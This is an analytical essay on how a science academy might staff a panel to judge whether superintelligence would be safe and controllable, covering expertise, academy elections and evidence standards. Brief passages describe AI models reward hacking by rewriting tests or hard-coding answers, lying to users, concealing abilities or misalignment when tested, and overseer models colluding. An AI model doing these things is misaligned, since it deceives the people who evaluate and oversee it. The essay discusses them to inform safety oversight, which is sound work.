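# Elected academy membership and expertise in AI alignment: staffing a superintelligence safety panel

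## What science academies are and what a superintelligence panel would be asked

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from new technologies, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did many people outside computer science. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) also lists a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former president of Ireland among the signatories. The statement later passed 71,000 signatures, about 5,000 of them from the campaign group Ekō.

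The Statement sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition. The first is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and the second is strong support from the public. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. If Russell is right, the first condition matters more, because it is the safety test a developer would have to pass. But the Institute named no one to judge whether a developer had passed it, and the Statement includes no method for measuring consensus and no threshold for "broad".

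Polls and other familiar tools can at least measure public buy-in. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reported a national US poll in which 64% of respondents held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Scientific agreement is harder to measure. Governments that want to know what scientists think often ask a national academy of science, so an academy is a natural candidate to judge whether that agreement exists.

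An academy panel is only one candidate for making this judgment, and other proposals give it to someone else. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, gives no condition for lifting the ban. It describes a new federal agency and a new board of AI experts to advise it, but no role for an academy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt, sets out how a prohibition like the Statement's could operate between states. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would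 govern the agreement. Governments would therefore make the decision, though they would presumably still need somebody to tell them what the science supports.

### Superintelligence and alignment

Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is close to the Statement's preamble, which concerns systems that outperform all humans, by a wide margin, on essentially every such task. Other definitions are broader. Hardin's press release for the Statement refers to "most cognitive tasks" and omits the wide margin. Sanders and Casar include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which the best models of 2026 arguably do already. The definition determines when a panel would have to be called on, and may also affect how much time it has. Scher and colleagues expect AI at roughly human level to come before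 superintelligence, and they warn that such AI could take over AI research and reach superintelligence within months or a few years.

Alignment is the research problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and of verifying that they do. It is a problem because developers train a model's behaviour instead of writing it line by line. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions or trillions of numerical weights until the model's outputs score well, and nobody can reliably tell from those weights why the model made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. One familiar failure is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the job. A coding model asked to repair a program so that it passes its tests may rewrite the tests, or add code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.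 Either way, it can get a perfect score while the program is still broken. Scher and colleagues note that current models, especially those trained to reason at length, tend to reward hack and to lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts.

This is a nuisance in office software, but it is a central problem for a safety panel, which would rely on tests. A model that has learned to satisfy the test instead of the person who set it might also pass a safety evaluation for the wrong reason. The panel would therefore need to consider verification, the second half of the definition, at least as much as the first.

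### How an academy honours and how it advises

An academy is a national body of scientists or engineers. Its existing members elect new ones as an honour, and it advises government, mostly through reports.

The main example here is the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, three academies that work as one adviser. The oldest, the National Academy of Sciences, is a private institution created by an Act of Congress that Abraham Lincoln signed in 1863. The engineering academy followed in 1964 and the medical one in 1970. In all three, existing members elect new members (some academies call them fellows) for outstanding past work in their fields, not to answer a particular question.

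Academies in other countries combine the same two functions. The Royal Society in London, founded in 1660, elects fellows and publishes policy reports for the British government and public. The Leopoldina, founded in 1652 and Germany's national academy since 2008, elects members and issues statements to politicians on scientific questions. The Chinese Academy of Sciences elects academicians, but it is also a state institution that employs many scientists in about a hundred research institutes of its own.

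The National Academies produce advice through a different process from the one they use to elect members. A sponsor pays for a study, and a written statement of task sets out what it must address. The National Academies then appoint a study committee to write that one report. If it is a consensus study report, independent reviewers criticise the draft, and the finished text becomes the National Academies' position on the task. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) went through this process with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Two elected members, Bryna Kra and Barbara Grosz, oversaw the review. The reviewers did not have to endorse the conclusions and did not see the final draft before release. The committee and the institution were responsible for the content.

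Appointed committees write the reports, and the people on them need not be elected members of an academy. The National Academies' *Purpose*, a page on the institution's aims, describes thousands of volunteer experts a year, including elected members, and only two of the ten people who completed the machine-learning study were members of an academy. Having hardly any alignment researchers among its elected members would therefore not by itself prevent an academy from appointing a competent panel, though it might affect how well the academy could choose one.

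The National Academies' publications differ in whose views they represent. A rapid expert consultation is a short document on a narrow topic. The institution reviews it before release, but the discussion represents the views of its named authors, and it contains no policy recommendations. Remarks in workshop proceedings represent only the views of the participants who made them. If a superintelligence panel's answer is meant to represent the academy's own view, a consensus study report is the appropriate format.

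### What the National Academies have done on AI

The National Academies published an overview of their AI work on 24 September 2026, the day after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. Kearney (2026), in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, picked out work in four areas:

- the responsible use of AI in research, which a group of experts took up in 2024;
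- the future of work, where a consensus study report urged near real-time tracking of AI's progress and its effects on workers, as Blatt (2024), in *U.S. Should Build Capacity to Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments*, summarised it;
- biotechnology, in a consensus study report on benefits and risks;
- cybersecurity, in a rapid expert consultation from 2026.

Some of the four projects relate to safety in the ordinary sense, but none is about alignment. The biotechnology report, for instance, deals with misuse, where a person uses a capable tool to do harm. Alignment concerns a different danger, that the tool does something neither its developer nor its user wanted.

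The longer list on the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence* page gives much the same picture. Its entries, which go up to spring 2026, range from weather forecasting and cancer care to school curricula and the power demand of data centres. An April 2026 event on the security of AI systems included speakers from Microsoft, Meta and Qualcomm. The title closest to the subject of loss of control is "Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems", a perspective piece from April 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

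The 2025 machine-learning study is the closest precedent, though not a very close one. Its committee defined safety in terms of safety-critical systems, mainly physical ones with a machine-learning component, in which a person may be a passenger, a bystander or a pilot. The concern is that a component will fail in conditions its designers did not foresee. The committee excluded cybersecurity and any deep treatment of the human role. It produced a research agenda and had no particular system to approve or reject.

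The National Academies also do not appear to have announced a study of alignment or loss of control between the September overview and early December 2026. They have done other work on AI. *Call for Experts* (2026), from COSSA, an association of social science organisations, relayed a request for people to join a new National Academies standing committee on the use of AI in science. The committee's remit includes "alignment with societal values", but the phrase refers to how scientists conduct research, not to controlling a model. A National Academies workshop in late October, *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System*, came closer to the subject, though only for one industry. One topic for discussion was whether it is realistic to envision AI agents running a power grid autonomously.

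The National Academies already have a Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Emerging Impacts, which follows technical advances and can itself identify topics for rapid expert consultations or consensus studies. In principle, a study of alignment could begin without a request from Congress, if someone paid for it.

### The charge

If a government did ask for a panel, the panel would need a statement of task. The obvious source for its wording is the Statement's first condition, but the meanings of several words in that condition are less settled than they look.

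"Consensus" is the most troublesome term. In the Statement it means agreement across the scientific community at large, but in a consensus study report it means agreement within the authoring committee, perhaps a dozen people. A committee could agree unanimously that the field is divided, or it could agree that a system is safe while much of the field dissents. In the second case the academy would have a consensus report, but the Statement's condition would not be met. A usable charge would have to specify whether the panel is to report what researchers believe or judge the evidence itself.

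Reporting what researchers believe also takes judgment. Scher and colleagues maintain that there is broad consensus in the field that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. Part of their evidence is a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences. Asked to suppose that AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. That is an alarming number for any technology, but a developer could accurately point out that 62% did not go that high. The survey suggests that researchers in 2023 were some way from agreeing that AI is safe. Someone would still have to decide how much dissent a "broad" consensus can contain.

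The Statement requires agreement that superintelligence *will* be developed safely. A declaration of principles from the Future of Life Institute in March 2026 has nearly the same sentence with *can* in place of *will*. A sound method is enough to support agreement that it can be done safely, but agreement that it will be requires a forecast about particular companies, including whether they would stick to the method with a competitor close behind.

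"Safely" and "controllably" are also separate requirements. A system might obey its operators perfectly and still be dangerous because of who the operators are. Bengio, in a comment that Hardin quoted, set the very high standard that AI systems be "fundamentally incapable of harming people", through misalignment or malicious use. A panel that adopted this standard would need experts on misuse as well as alignment, and it would probably say no for a long time.

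Finally, the prohibition covers development, so the panel would have to answer before the system existed. An aviation regulator can ask for a test flight, but this panel would have only a developer's plan, theoretical arguments, and experiments on weaker models. Scher and colleagues argue that the harder alignment problems are likely to appear only at levels of capability where people could not recover from a failure. If that is correct, good results on weaker models would be necessary but not sufficient, and much would depend on how well the panellists could judge whether those results would hold for a superintelligence.

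A sponsor could still simply ask the academy whether there is broad scientific consensus that the proposed superintelligence would be safe and controllable.

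## Deciding what expertise the panel needs

An academy could not recruit for a charge that broad, because no one specialises in whether a superintelligence would be safe and controllable. It would have to break the charge into smaller questions that identifiable groups of people already work on, and decide how well the panellists must know each subject. Some questions may need people who have done the research themselves, while for others it may be enough to understand the people who do it.

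### Doing the research and being able to discuss it

Contributory expertise is the ability to do original work in a field, and interactional expertise is the ability to follow and question the field's specialists competently without doing their research. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans drew this distinction in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), while asking who should take part in technical decisions that affect the public. They start from the core-set, the scientists whose own experiments or theories bear directly on a dispute, perhaps only a dozen or so people. On their account, scientists from other fields have no more authority on the disputed point than any other citizen. These outsiders also tend to become certain sooner than the core-set does, because they learn about the dispute from summaries that leave out most of the doubts.

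That result is awkward for an academy, because a committee of distinguished chemists, physicists and computer scientists could know less about alignment than the specialists do and still be more confident about it.

Interactional expertise is harder to acquire than its name suggests. Collins acquired his by spending years among the physicists who were building LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory with detectors four kilometres long. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) quotes an argument from 2000 between Collins and LIGO's director, Barry Barish. Barish maintained that the noise in the team's 40-metre prototype was already low enough, and that the extra length of the full-size machine would supply the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had been using power recycling, a configuration that the full-size machine would need in order to get enough light.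 It had not, so Collins asked whether the new configuration could introduce noise that the prototype had never shown. Barish agreed that it could, but he regarded such noise as tedious engineering rather than a fundamental obstacle.

A superintelligence panel would need to ask questions like these constantly, since a developer would also be arguing from a small system to a much larger one. But Collins drew on the arguments of a disaffected LIGO scientist, and he had been following the field for about five years. After nearly a decade, he passed a test in which judges tried to tell his answers from a physicist's, but the test excluded mathematical questions.

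Collins and Evans conjecture that someone this deeply immersed can match a practitioner's technical judgment. They point out that peer review already depends on people assessing work they do not do themselves. They also suspect that the ability fades without regular contact with practitioners, which matters in a field that changes as fast as AI. And they warn that a clear explanation of some science can make people feel they understand it when they do not. An eminent panellist who reads for a fortnight and then listens to a developer's well-prepared briefing runs this risk.

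### The competences, question by question

The table below divides the panel's charge by what someone would have to find out from a developer's evidence. Its third column shows roughly how these parts match the research areas in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the current edition of a statement of priorities for technical AI safety research. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) prepared this edition with more than 100 contributors.

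| Question for the panel | Competence | Closest research area | Expertise a panellist needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do the experiments on weaker models establish? | Training and evaluating frontier models | System evaluations | Contributory |
| Do the model's internal workings fit its behaviour in tests? | Interpretability | Verification | Contributory |
| Could people check the work of a system abler than they are? | Oversight of more capable systems | Controlling and evaluating highly capable AI systems | Contributory |
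| Why should results on weaker models hold for a superintelligence? | Alignment theory | Loss-of-control risk assessment | Interactional, if theorists testify |
| Could the system, or a thief, get round the safeguards? | Security | Secure evaluation infrastructure; control, monitoring and intervention | Contributory |
| Does the whole design survive the worst case? | Safety engineering | System safety assessment | Contributory in safety engineering, interactional in AI |
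| How strong is the evidence, and would the developer keep to the plan? | Statistics and forecasting | Downstream impact assessment, risk analysis and prediction | Contributory in statistics or forecasting, interactional in AI |
| Who could misuse the system, and could society absorb a failure? | Misuse and societal resilience | Societal resilience | Interactional, unless the charge covers misuse |

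The last row comes from the comparison with the Singapore Consensus. The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), had three main areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after deployment. The 2026 edition added societal resilience as a fourth because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. A list based only on the technical problem of alignment would probably have missed it. The comparison is less useful for judging whether a developer would keep to its plan under commercial pressure, since both editions concentrate on technical research and leave policy aside.

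The case for contributory expertise is clearest for training and evaluation. Tegmark and colleagues note that different evaluations of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple aspects of the experimental design. Someone who has run such evaluations knows to ask how the graders scored the answers, how many attempts the model had, and which runs the developer left out. A panel with only interactional expertise could follow the published results and still miss what the developer had not published. The panel would also have to consider that a model may understate its abilities or conceal misalignment if it detects that it is being tested. Casper and colleagues give priority to evaluations that still work in that situation.

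Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might reveal such concealment. Researchers try to identify what particular patterns of internal activity represent, then alter those patterns to check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. An explanation can look convincing but cover only part of what the model is doing. A panellist who has had this happen in their own work would know which further checks to demand. Without such a person, the panel would more or less have to accept the developer's interpretation of its own evidence.

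Researchers usually call the problem of overseeing more capable systems scalable oversight. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes it as the problem of correctly rewarding intended behaviour even where people cannot efficiently judge that behaviour. One approach is to have a second AI model criticise the first one's work, so a person needs to judge only the points in dispute. But the second model may share the first one's mistakes or cooperate with it. Frontier developers already use AI to oversee AI, and Casper and colleagues warn that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the resulting system. Researchers who have tried to defeat oversight schemes can recognise weaknesses that are not apparent from a written description. The same is true in security, where much of the skill lies in finding assumptions that designers did not know they were making.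 A panel of well-informed readers would mostly check whether the safeguards worked as described, instead of looking for a way round them as an attacker would.

In alignment theory, the gap between doing the research and discussing it is narrower, because so much of the work consists of definitions, arguments and proofs. A mathematician or philosopher who had argued with alignment theorists for several years could probably serve on the panel, though they might not know which promising ideas the theorists had already tried and abandoned. The panel could make up for this by taking evidence from people who had worked on those ideas.

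Safety engineers and statisticians would contribute from their own fields, so they need to have practised in them. They would need only interactional expertise in AI, but without it they might apply a sound method to a system they badly misunderstand. For misuse and resilience, panellists who can question outside witnesses may be enough, though they would miss practical details such as how quickly a hospital or a power company can repair its systems. Under Bengio's stricter standard, the panel would also need practising specialists in biological and cyber risks.

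One person may cover two of these rows, so each row does not need its own seat. But if each of the four AI rows marked "contributory" had only one specialist, nobody else on the panel could challenge that specialist's judgment. Two specialists per row would fill eight places on a committee of twelve, or fewer if some covered more than one row.

### Would general AI expertise be enough?

An academy's task would be much easier if any accomplished AI researcher could fill those places. The best available evidence on whether they could is a small survey. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of the people emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 100 of the rest were doctoral students. Two thirds of respondents were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry,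 and only 9% were AI safety researchers.

Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from alignment and four from machine learning. One of the alignment ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of capable agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as keeping themselves running, whatever their main goal is. It is a basic part of the argument that a system could be dangerous even if nobody designed it to be. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which does not match the detailed results.) For scalable oversight, 58% chose one of the bottom two categories, and for the alignment problem itself, a third did.

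Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research. The survey gives this some support, since 15% of respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI presumably read more about alignment, which could also explain the difference. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at 0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in answers. When Field had respondents read a short passage on AI, their opinions barely changed.

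Not knowing a term is also a fairly crude measure of ignorance, because researchers specialise and some may know an idea under another name. In the same survey, 41% of respondents had little or no familiarity with Markov random fields and 43% with empirical risk minimisation, both standard topics in machine learning. The sample was small and self-selected, respondents rated their own familiarity, and the vocabulary of alignment has probably spread since Field collected the answers. The survey is still decent evidence that an academy should not assume machine-learning researchers already know alignment, though it does not prove that they would judge the subject badly or could not learn it.

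The safety researchers in Field's survey knew slightly less about the machine-learning topics than other respondents did, so a panel made up entirely of alignment specialists might also have weaknesses. Field borrows a distinction between an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical one, which reasons about very advanced systems in the abstract. A panel judging a superintelligence from experiments on weaker models would need people comfortable with both.

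### The one-in-a-billion standard

Safety engineering is even further from ordinary machine learning. George Pappas, an engineer who chaired the National Academies' 2025 study of machine learning in safety-critical systems, said that people in machine learning may be happy with 95% or 97% performance, whereas engineers want an error rate of one in a billion in a safety-critical system (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). A system that is right 97% of the time makes 30 million times as many errors as that standard allows.

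Testing alone could hardly establish such a rate. If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A tester would therefore need about three billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a billion. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way when it recognises a test, and neither assumption is safe for a superintelligence.

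Engineers reduce the problem partly through design. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who served on Pappas's committee, said in the webinar Frueh covered that machine learning has generally focused on average accuracy, while safety-critical work is concerned with the worst case. Dietterich and Pappas recommended guardrails that detect a likely mistake and switch to a more reliable backup. Pappas added that safety engineers restrict the conditions in which a system operates, whereas machine-learning researchers want a model that works everywhere. This difference is a problem for the panel because superintelligence is by definition good at nearly everything. There may be no narrow set of conditions to restrict it to, and no backup of comparable ability.

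However, the panel should not adopt one in a billion as its pass mark. That standard suits a component that repeats the same job, such as detecting pedestrians, but it has no obvious meaning for a single, irreversible loss of control. A car also does not try to defeat its guardrail, as a superintelligent system might. A safety engineer would bring the habit of starting from the worst case and asking what happens after each safeguard fails. Alignment and security specialists would have to explain how the system itself might cause those failures.

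### How far alignment specialists agree

If the panel needs specialists, their judgment ought to be better than guesswork. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) offer a rare measurement of how consistently alignment researchers judge work in their own field. They wanted to test whether AI models could evaluate safety research and needed human judgments for comparison, so they recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. The researchers scored 135 research proposals, all written by an AI model, from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

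The researchers' preferences agreed with their colleagues' 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards, about what chance would give (50%). Agreement reached 68% only among judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experienced researchers would match the expert labels on these pairs 77% of the time. A stricter method of comparison gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. The best AI model matched the labels 60% of the time.

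An academy could easily misread the 77%, which is the rate of agreement on pairs that the study's designers had selected for being easy to agree on. The study also had no independent answers to check the labels against, so if all ten researchers shared the same mistaken idea of good research, they would agree just as often. And they were choosing the better of two proposed projects, which is quite different from deciding whether a finished safety argument is sound. Someone could be good at choosing projects and wrong about superintelligence, or the reverse.

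The recorded discussions are in some ways more useful to a panel than the headline figure. In 17% of cases, the researchers disagreed because one had misread the proposal, and in another 9% because one did not know about earlier work. A committee that meets for months can correct errors like these. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave, and 21% came from different views of what makes a project valuable. Expectations about future systems are central to the panel's charge, and more discussion may not settle disagreements about them.

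### Choosing between rival experts

Panellists who are not alignment specialists, and the government that receives the panel's report, will therefore have to choose between experts who disagree. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice who cannot check the claims directly could be justified in trusting one expert over another. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

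Novices can seldom judge whether an expert's premises are true, but they can notice when one side keeps answering the other's objections while its own go unanswered. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one, and cautions that quick, polished speakers can appear better informed than they are. In alignment, a developer's representatives may have far more practice at presenting than a theorist. The panel could reduce that advantage by having the two sides exchange objections and replies in writing. Members with interactional expertise would also judge the exchange better than Goldman's novice, since they could often tell whether a reply met the objection.

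Counting experts is tempting when the Statement requires "broad scientific consensus". But numbers count only to the extent that the experts reached their views independently, as Goldman shows with a little probability. Suppose expert X is four times as likely to call a system safe when it is safe as when it is not. If the panel began with even odds, X's endorsement should move it to odds of four to one that the system is safe. The effect of a second endorsement, from Y, depends on this ratio:

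P(Y agrees, given that X says "safe" and the system is safe) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X says "safe" and the system is unsafe)

If Y examined the evidence separately and is as reliable as X, the ratio is also four, and the odds rise to sixteen to one. If Y would be just as likely to agree with X when X was wrong as when X was right, the ratio is one and the odds don't change, however many such experts agree. Alignment is a small field in which many people read the same papers and go through the same programmes, so the panel should find out how each expert reached a conclusion before it counts how many agree. Agreement from an expert who heard X's reasons, looked hard for flaws and found none is still some evidence.

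Third-party appraisals of expertise include degrees, jobs and other credentials. Alignment has no settled system of professional certification, and most appraisals of its researchers come from employers, funders and colleagues in the same small field, so they may be accurate but are not very independent. Election to an academy is also a third-party appraisal, but usually of work outside alignment.

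To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Researchers whose employers hope to build superintelligence have a similar conflict of interest. But Goldman also notes that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to improve its funding, and a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk has some reason to find that the risk is serious. Knowing about experts' interests is less help in choosing between two sides when both have them.

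Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. An ordinary person today cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see who was right. Alignment researchers also make claims that can later be checked, for instance about whether next year's models will cheat on their tests, and an academy could collect and score these claims. But claims about superintelligence can be checked only after someone has built it. If Scher and colleagues are right about how late the harder problems appear, an optimist could be right about every earlier model and still be wrong about the one in which those problems appear.

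### Expertise on a system that does not exist

Some people are experts on superintelligence in the weaker of two senses that Goldman allows, in that they know the existing evidence and arguments thoroughly. In his strong sense, an expert has a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions correctly. Nobody can show that they meet this standard for superintelligence, which supports the objection that nobody can be an expert on a system that does not exist. The panel would have to settle for people who meet the strong standard for current models and the weaker one for superintelligence.

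The panel would be judging something that does not yet exist, but experts can do this and have done it before. Engineers approve bridges from drawings. Goldman gives the example of the first moon landing, for which rocket scientists had to pick a workable series of steps from indefinitely many possibilities before anyone had landed a spacecraft there. Barish was prepared to build LIGO's detectors based on a prototype one hundredth of their length, and LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015.

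But these cases had three advantages that the panel would lack: the physics was well tested, people could have tried again after a failure, and detector noise could not deliberately mislead physicists, as a superintelligence might. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, also cites evidence that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance. If that holds for alignment, a panellist's overall hunch that a superintelligence would be safe is very weak evidence, however good their publications are.

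The panel could rely less on hunches by asking its specialists narrower questions, such as whether an experiment supports the developer's claim, and what else would have to be true for the result to apply to a superintelligence. People who know current systems well can often answer the first question and can at least say what evidence would bear on the second. This makes it easier to find experts who can justify rejecting a developer's case than experts who can justify accepting it. The panel can reject a case after finding one serious flaw, which may well be visible in experiments on existing models, but to accept it the panel would have to be confident that no such flaw remains, including any that would appear only in a system nobody has built yet.

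## Searching the elected membership for that expertise

An academy that had to fill these places would probably start with its own members, whose work it has already vetted. It would need only about eight practising AI specialists. Even the National Academy of Sciences, which had 2,705 active members after its April 2026 election, might struggle to find them, because the election procedure makes it hard for people from a young field to get in.

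### How the National Academy of Sciences elects its members

Under the bylaws of the National Academy of Sciences (2025), an existing member must propose each candidate, and the candidate must be a US citizen. Alignment researchers have few or no colleagues in the academy to propose them, so the first to be elected would need sponsors from neighbouring fields. The citizenship rule also excludes many of them, since some of the main research groups are in London and many researchers in California come from abroad.

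Non-citizens can become international members, who may endorse candidates but cannot hold office or vote in the academy's elections. The academy can elect at most 30 a year, and no more than 15% of them may live in the United States. That leaves at most four places a year, across all of science, for non-citizens who live there.

The sponsor then fills in a short form with room for a 50-word citation, a 250-word statement and a list of up to 12 publications. This suits a chemist whose reaction is already in the textbooks. Alignment researchers often publish in company reports, preprints and online posts, and often in large teams, so a sponsor would have to use some of the 250 words to explain the field and the candidate's own contribution.

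Most nominations go to a section, a group of members from one discipline. The section votes twice in the autumn. Candidates need 40% of the votes in the first ballot and two thirds in the second. The 2013 version of the National Academy of Sciences' *NAS Section Procedures* adds that, in the computing section, a ballot counts only if the voter endorses at least half of the candidates. This helps unfamiliar candidates a little, because voters cannot support just two or three favourites. An alignment researcher would still need two-thirds approval from voters, most of whom work on other subjects, such as algorithms or cryptography.

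Candidates whose work falls between two disciplines can stand in two sections at once. They need only 25% support in each section at first, and then a majority in both. This might suit someone who works between computing and statistics, but they would need a sponsor in each section.

A committee for each of six broad classes of science then ranks the nominees from its sections. The academy's Council decides how many places each class gets, and the committee can list up to one and a half times that number. The APS Observer's *Getting in*, an article from the 1990s, quotes the psychologist Richard Thompson on how hard it is to merge "three apples, three oranges, three lemons, and three grapes" into a single list. James McGaugh, another psychologist, said in the same article that committee members could compare how strongly each nominee's own section had voted for them. According to the immunology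 section's procedures, candidates need about 80% of the section's votes to compete at this stage. If computing is similar, the formal threshold of two thirds may not be enough in practice. That would hurt candidates from AI alignment, because computer scientists disagree about the field's main concern, loss of control over AI.

The whole membership votes next. Each voter must support between one third and two thirds of the nominees in every class, so astronomers and botanists help decide which computer scientists get in. The members present at the annual meeting in April then approve the final list by a two-thirds majority. They can elect no more than 120 people a year, not counting international members.

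With each of these steps, the voters know less about the nominee's field, and the nominee has to win them over every time. None of the steps is biased against alignment in particular. In the 1990s, Thompson's section started with about 50 names each year, cut them to 12 to 15, and sent about three to the class committee. The academy elected only 60 people a year then, so competition may be less severe now.

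### How late election comes

The best evidence on timing comes from *Gender gaps at the academies* (Card, DellaVigna and colleagues, 2023), a study of election to two American academies. It reconstructed the publication records of psychologists, economists and mathematicians and measured the time between new members' first paper in a leading journal and their election. For the National Academy of Sciences between 2000 and 2019, the average was 28 years in mathematics, 30 in psychology and 32.5 in economics, up from 22, 19 and 26 years between 1960 and 1979. Someone who published a first such paper at 28 and waited the recent average would be between 56 and 61 at election.

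Card and colleagues did not study computing. Their method suits fields that rely on journals, and machine-learning researchers mostly publish in conference proceedings. The wait for election could therefore be shorter in computing. If it were the same as in the fields they studied, a researcher whose first alignment paper appeared in 2016 would join the academy between 2044 and 2049.

*Characteristics and structural imbalances of biomedical academicians in China* reports the age at election of 284 biomedical members of the country's science and engineering academies. Their average age when elected was 57.6, with a range of 39 to 76, and 37 (13%) were under 50.

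The Royal Society's *Diversity data report 2023/24* (2025) gives Fellows' current ages instead. In that year, 14% were 59 or younger, 45% were between 60 and 75, and 41% were 76 or older. Fellows keep the title for life, so these figures are a poor guide to when they joined but a better guide to whom the society could ask to serve on a panel.

### Why academies wait

Late election has advantages, and some of them matter for a safety panel. A scientific result can look important for five years and then turn out to be wrong, or right but of little use. After 25 or 30 years, other people have usually tried to build on it. If track records are the best evidence outsiders have about experts, as Goldman thinks, an academy that waits has more of that evidence.

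Older members also depend less on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. A retired professor does not need a job, a grant or computing time from one of them, whereas a researcher of 30 may need all three. A panel would also need people who can tell a confident colleague that the evidence is not good enough, and many members have spent decades judging other people's work. McGaugh said that they are "pretty mature by the time they are elected" and have generally sat through many promotion decisions or edited journals.

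Thirty years of sound results in physics are very weak evidence that a physicist could find the flaw in a developer's safety test. Experience of frontier models goes out of date quickly, and interactional expertise may fade too. Some members in their late seventies may not want to spend a year reading about training methods that did not exist when they retired.

Age is therefore most useful in a panel's chair and in members who weigh evidence from their own established fields. It helps much less with the four competences that require recent research experience. An academy could protect younger panellists from career pressure in other ways, such as paying their salaries, but it has no comparable way to give a retired chemist five years of experience in interpretability research.

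### Counting the class of April 2026

The National Academy of Sciences announced its latest class of 120 members on 28 April 2026 and listed their posts at the time of election. Seventeen have "emeritus" or "emerita" in their titles.

In the count below, people are in computing or machine learning if their listed post mentions computer science or machine learning, or if they work for a software or AI company. They are company employees if their listed employer is a business, and alignment researchers only if alignment is their main subject.

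| Group | New members | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Computing or machine learning | 10 | 8.3% |
| Employed by a company | 3 | 2.5% |
| Alignment as main research | 0 | 0% |

The ten are Scott Aaronson, Peter Bartlett, Andrei Broder, Robert Calderbank, Jianqing Fan, John Jumper, Dan Jurafsky, Cleve Moler, Sebastian Seung and Salil Vadhan. This count is generous, since Fan is mainly a statistician, Seung works on the brain, and Jumper used machine learning to predict the shapes of proteins. Also counting data science would add Eero Simoncelli, who studies the brain too.

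That year's class also included unusually many people in computing. The same rule gives only two people in the 2025 class, or four counting a roboticist and a visiting scientist at an institute for the theory of computing.

Broder works for Google, Jumper for its subsidiary Google DeepMind, and Moler for the software company MathWorks. The 2025 class had two company employees, both at drug makers. Current employers are an imperfect measure because they leave out part-time posts and earlier jobs.

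Aaronson, for example, is a theorist best known for quantum computing. In 2022 he began a two-year leave to work on safety at OpenAI. His main project there was a text watermark, which slightly biases a model's choice of words so that someone with the key can later detect that a machine wrote the passage. This helps against misuse, such as mass-produced propaganda, but it does not show whether a model is pursuing the goals its developer intended. Aaronson does not count as an alignment researcher here because safety has been a small part of his career. He would still be a much better candidate for the panel than most of the class, since he has worked at a frontier developer and no longer does.

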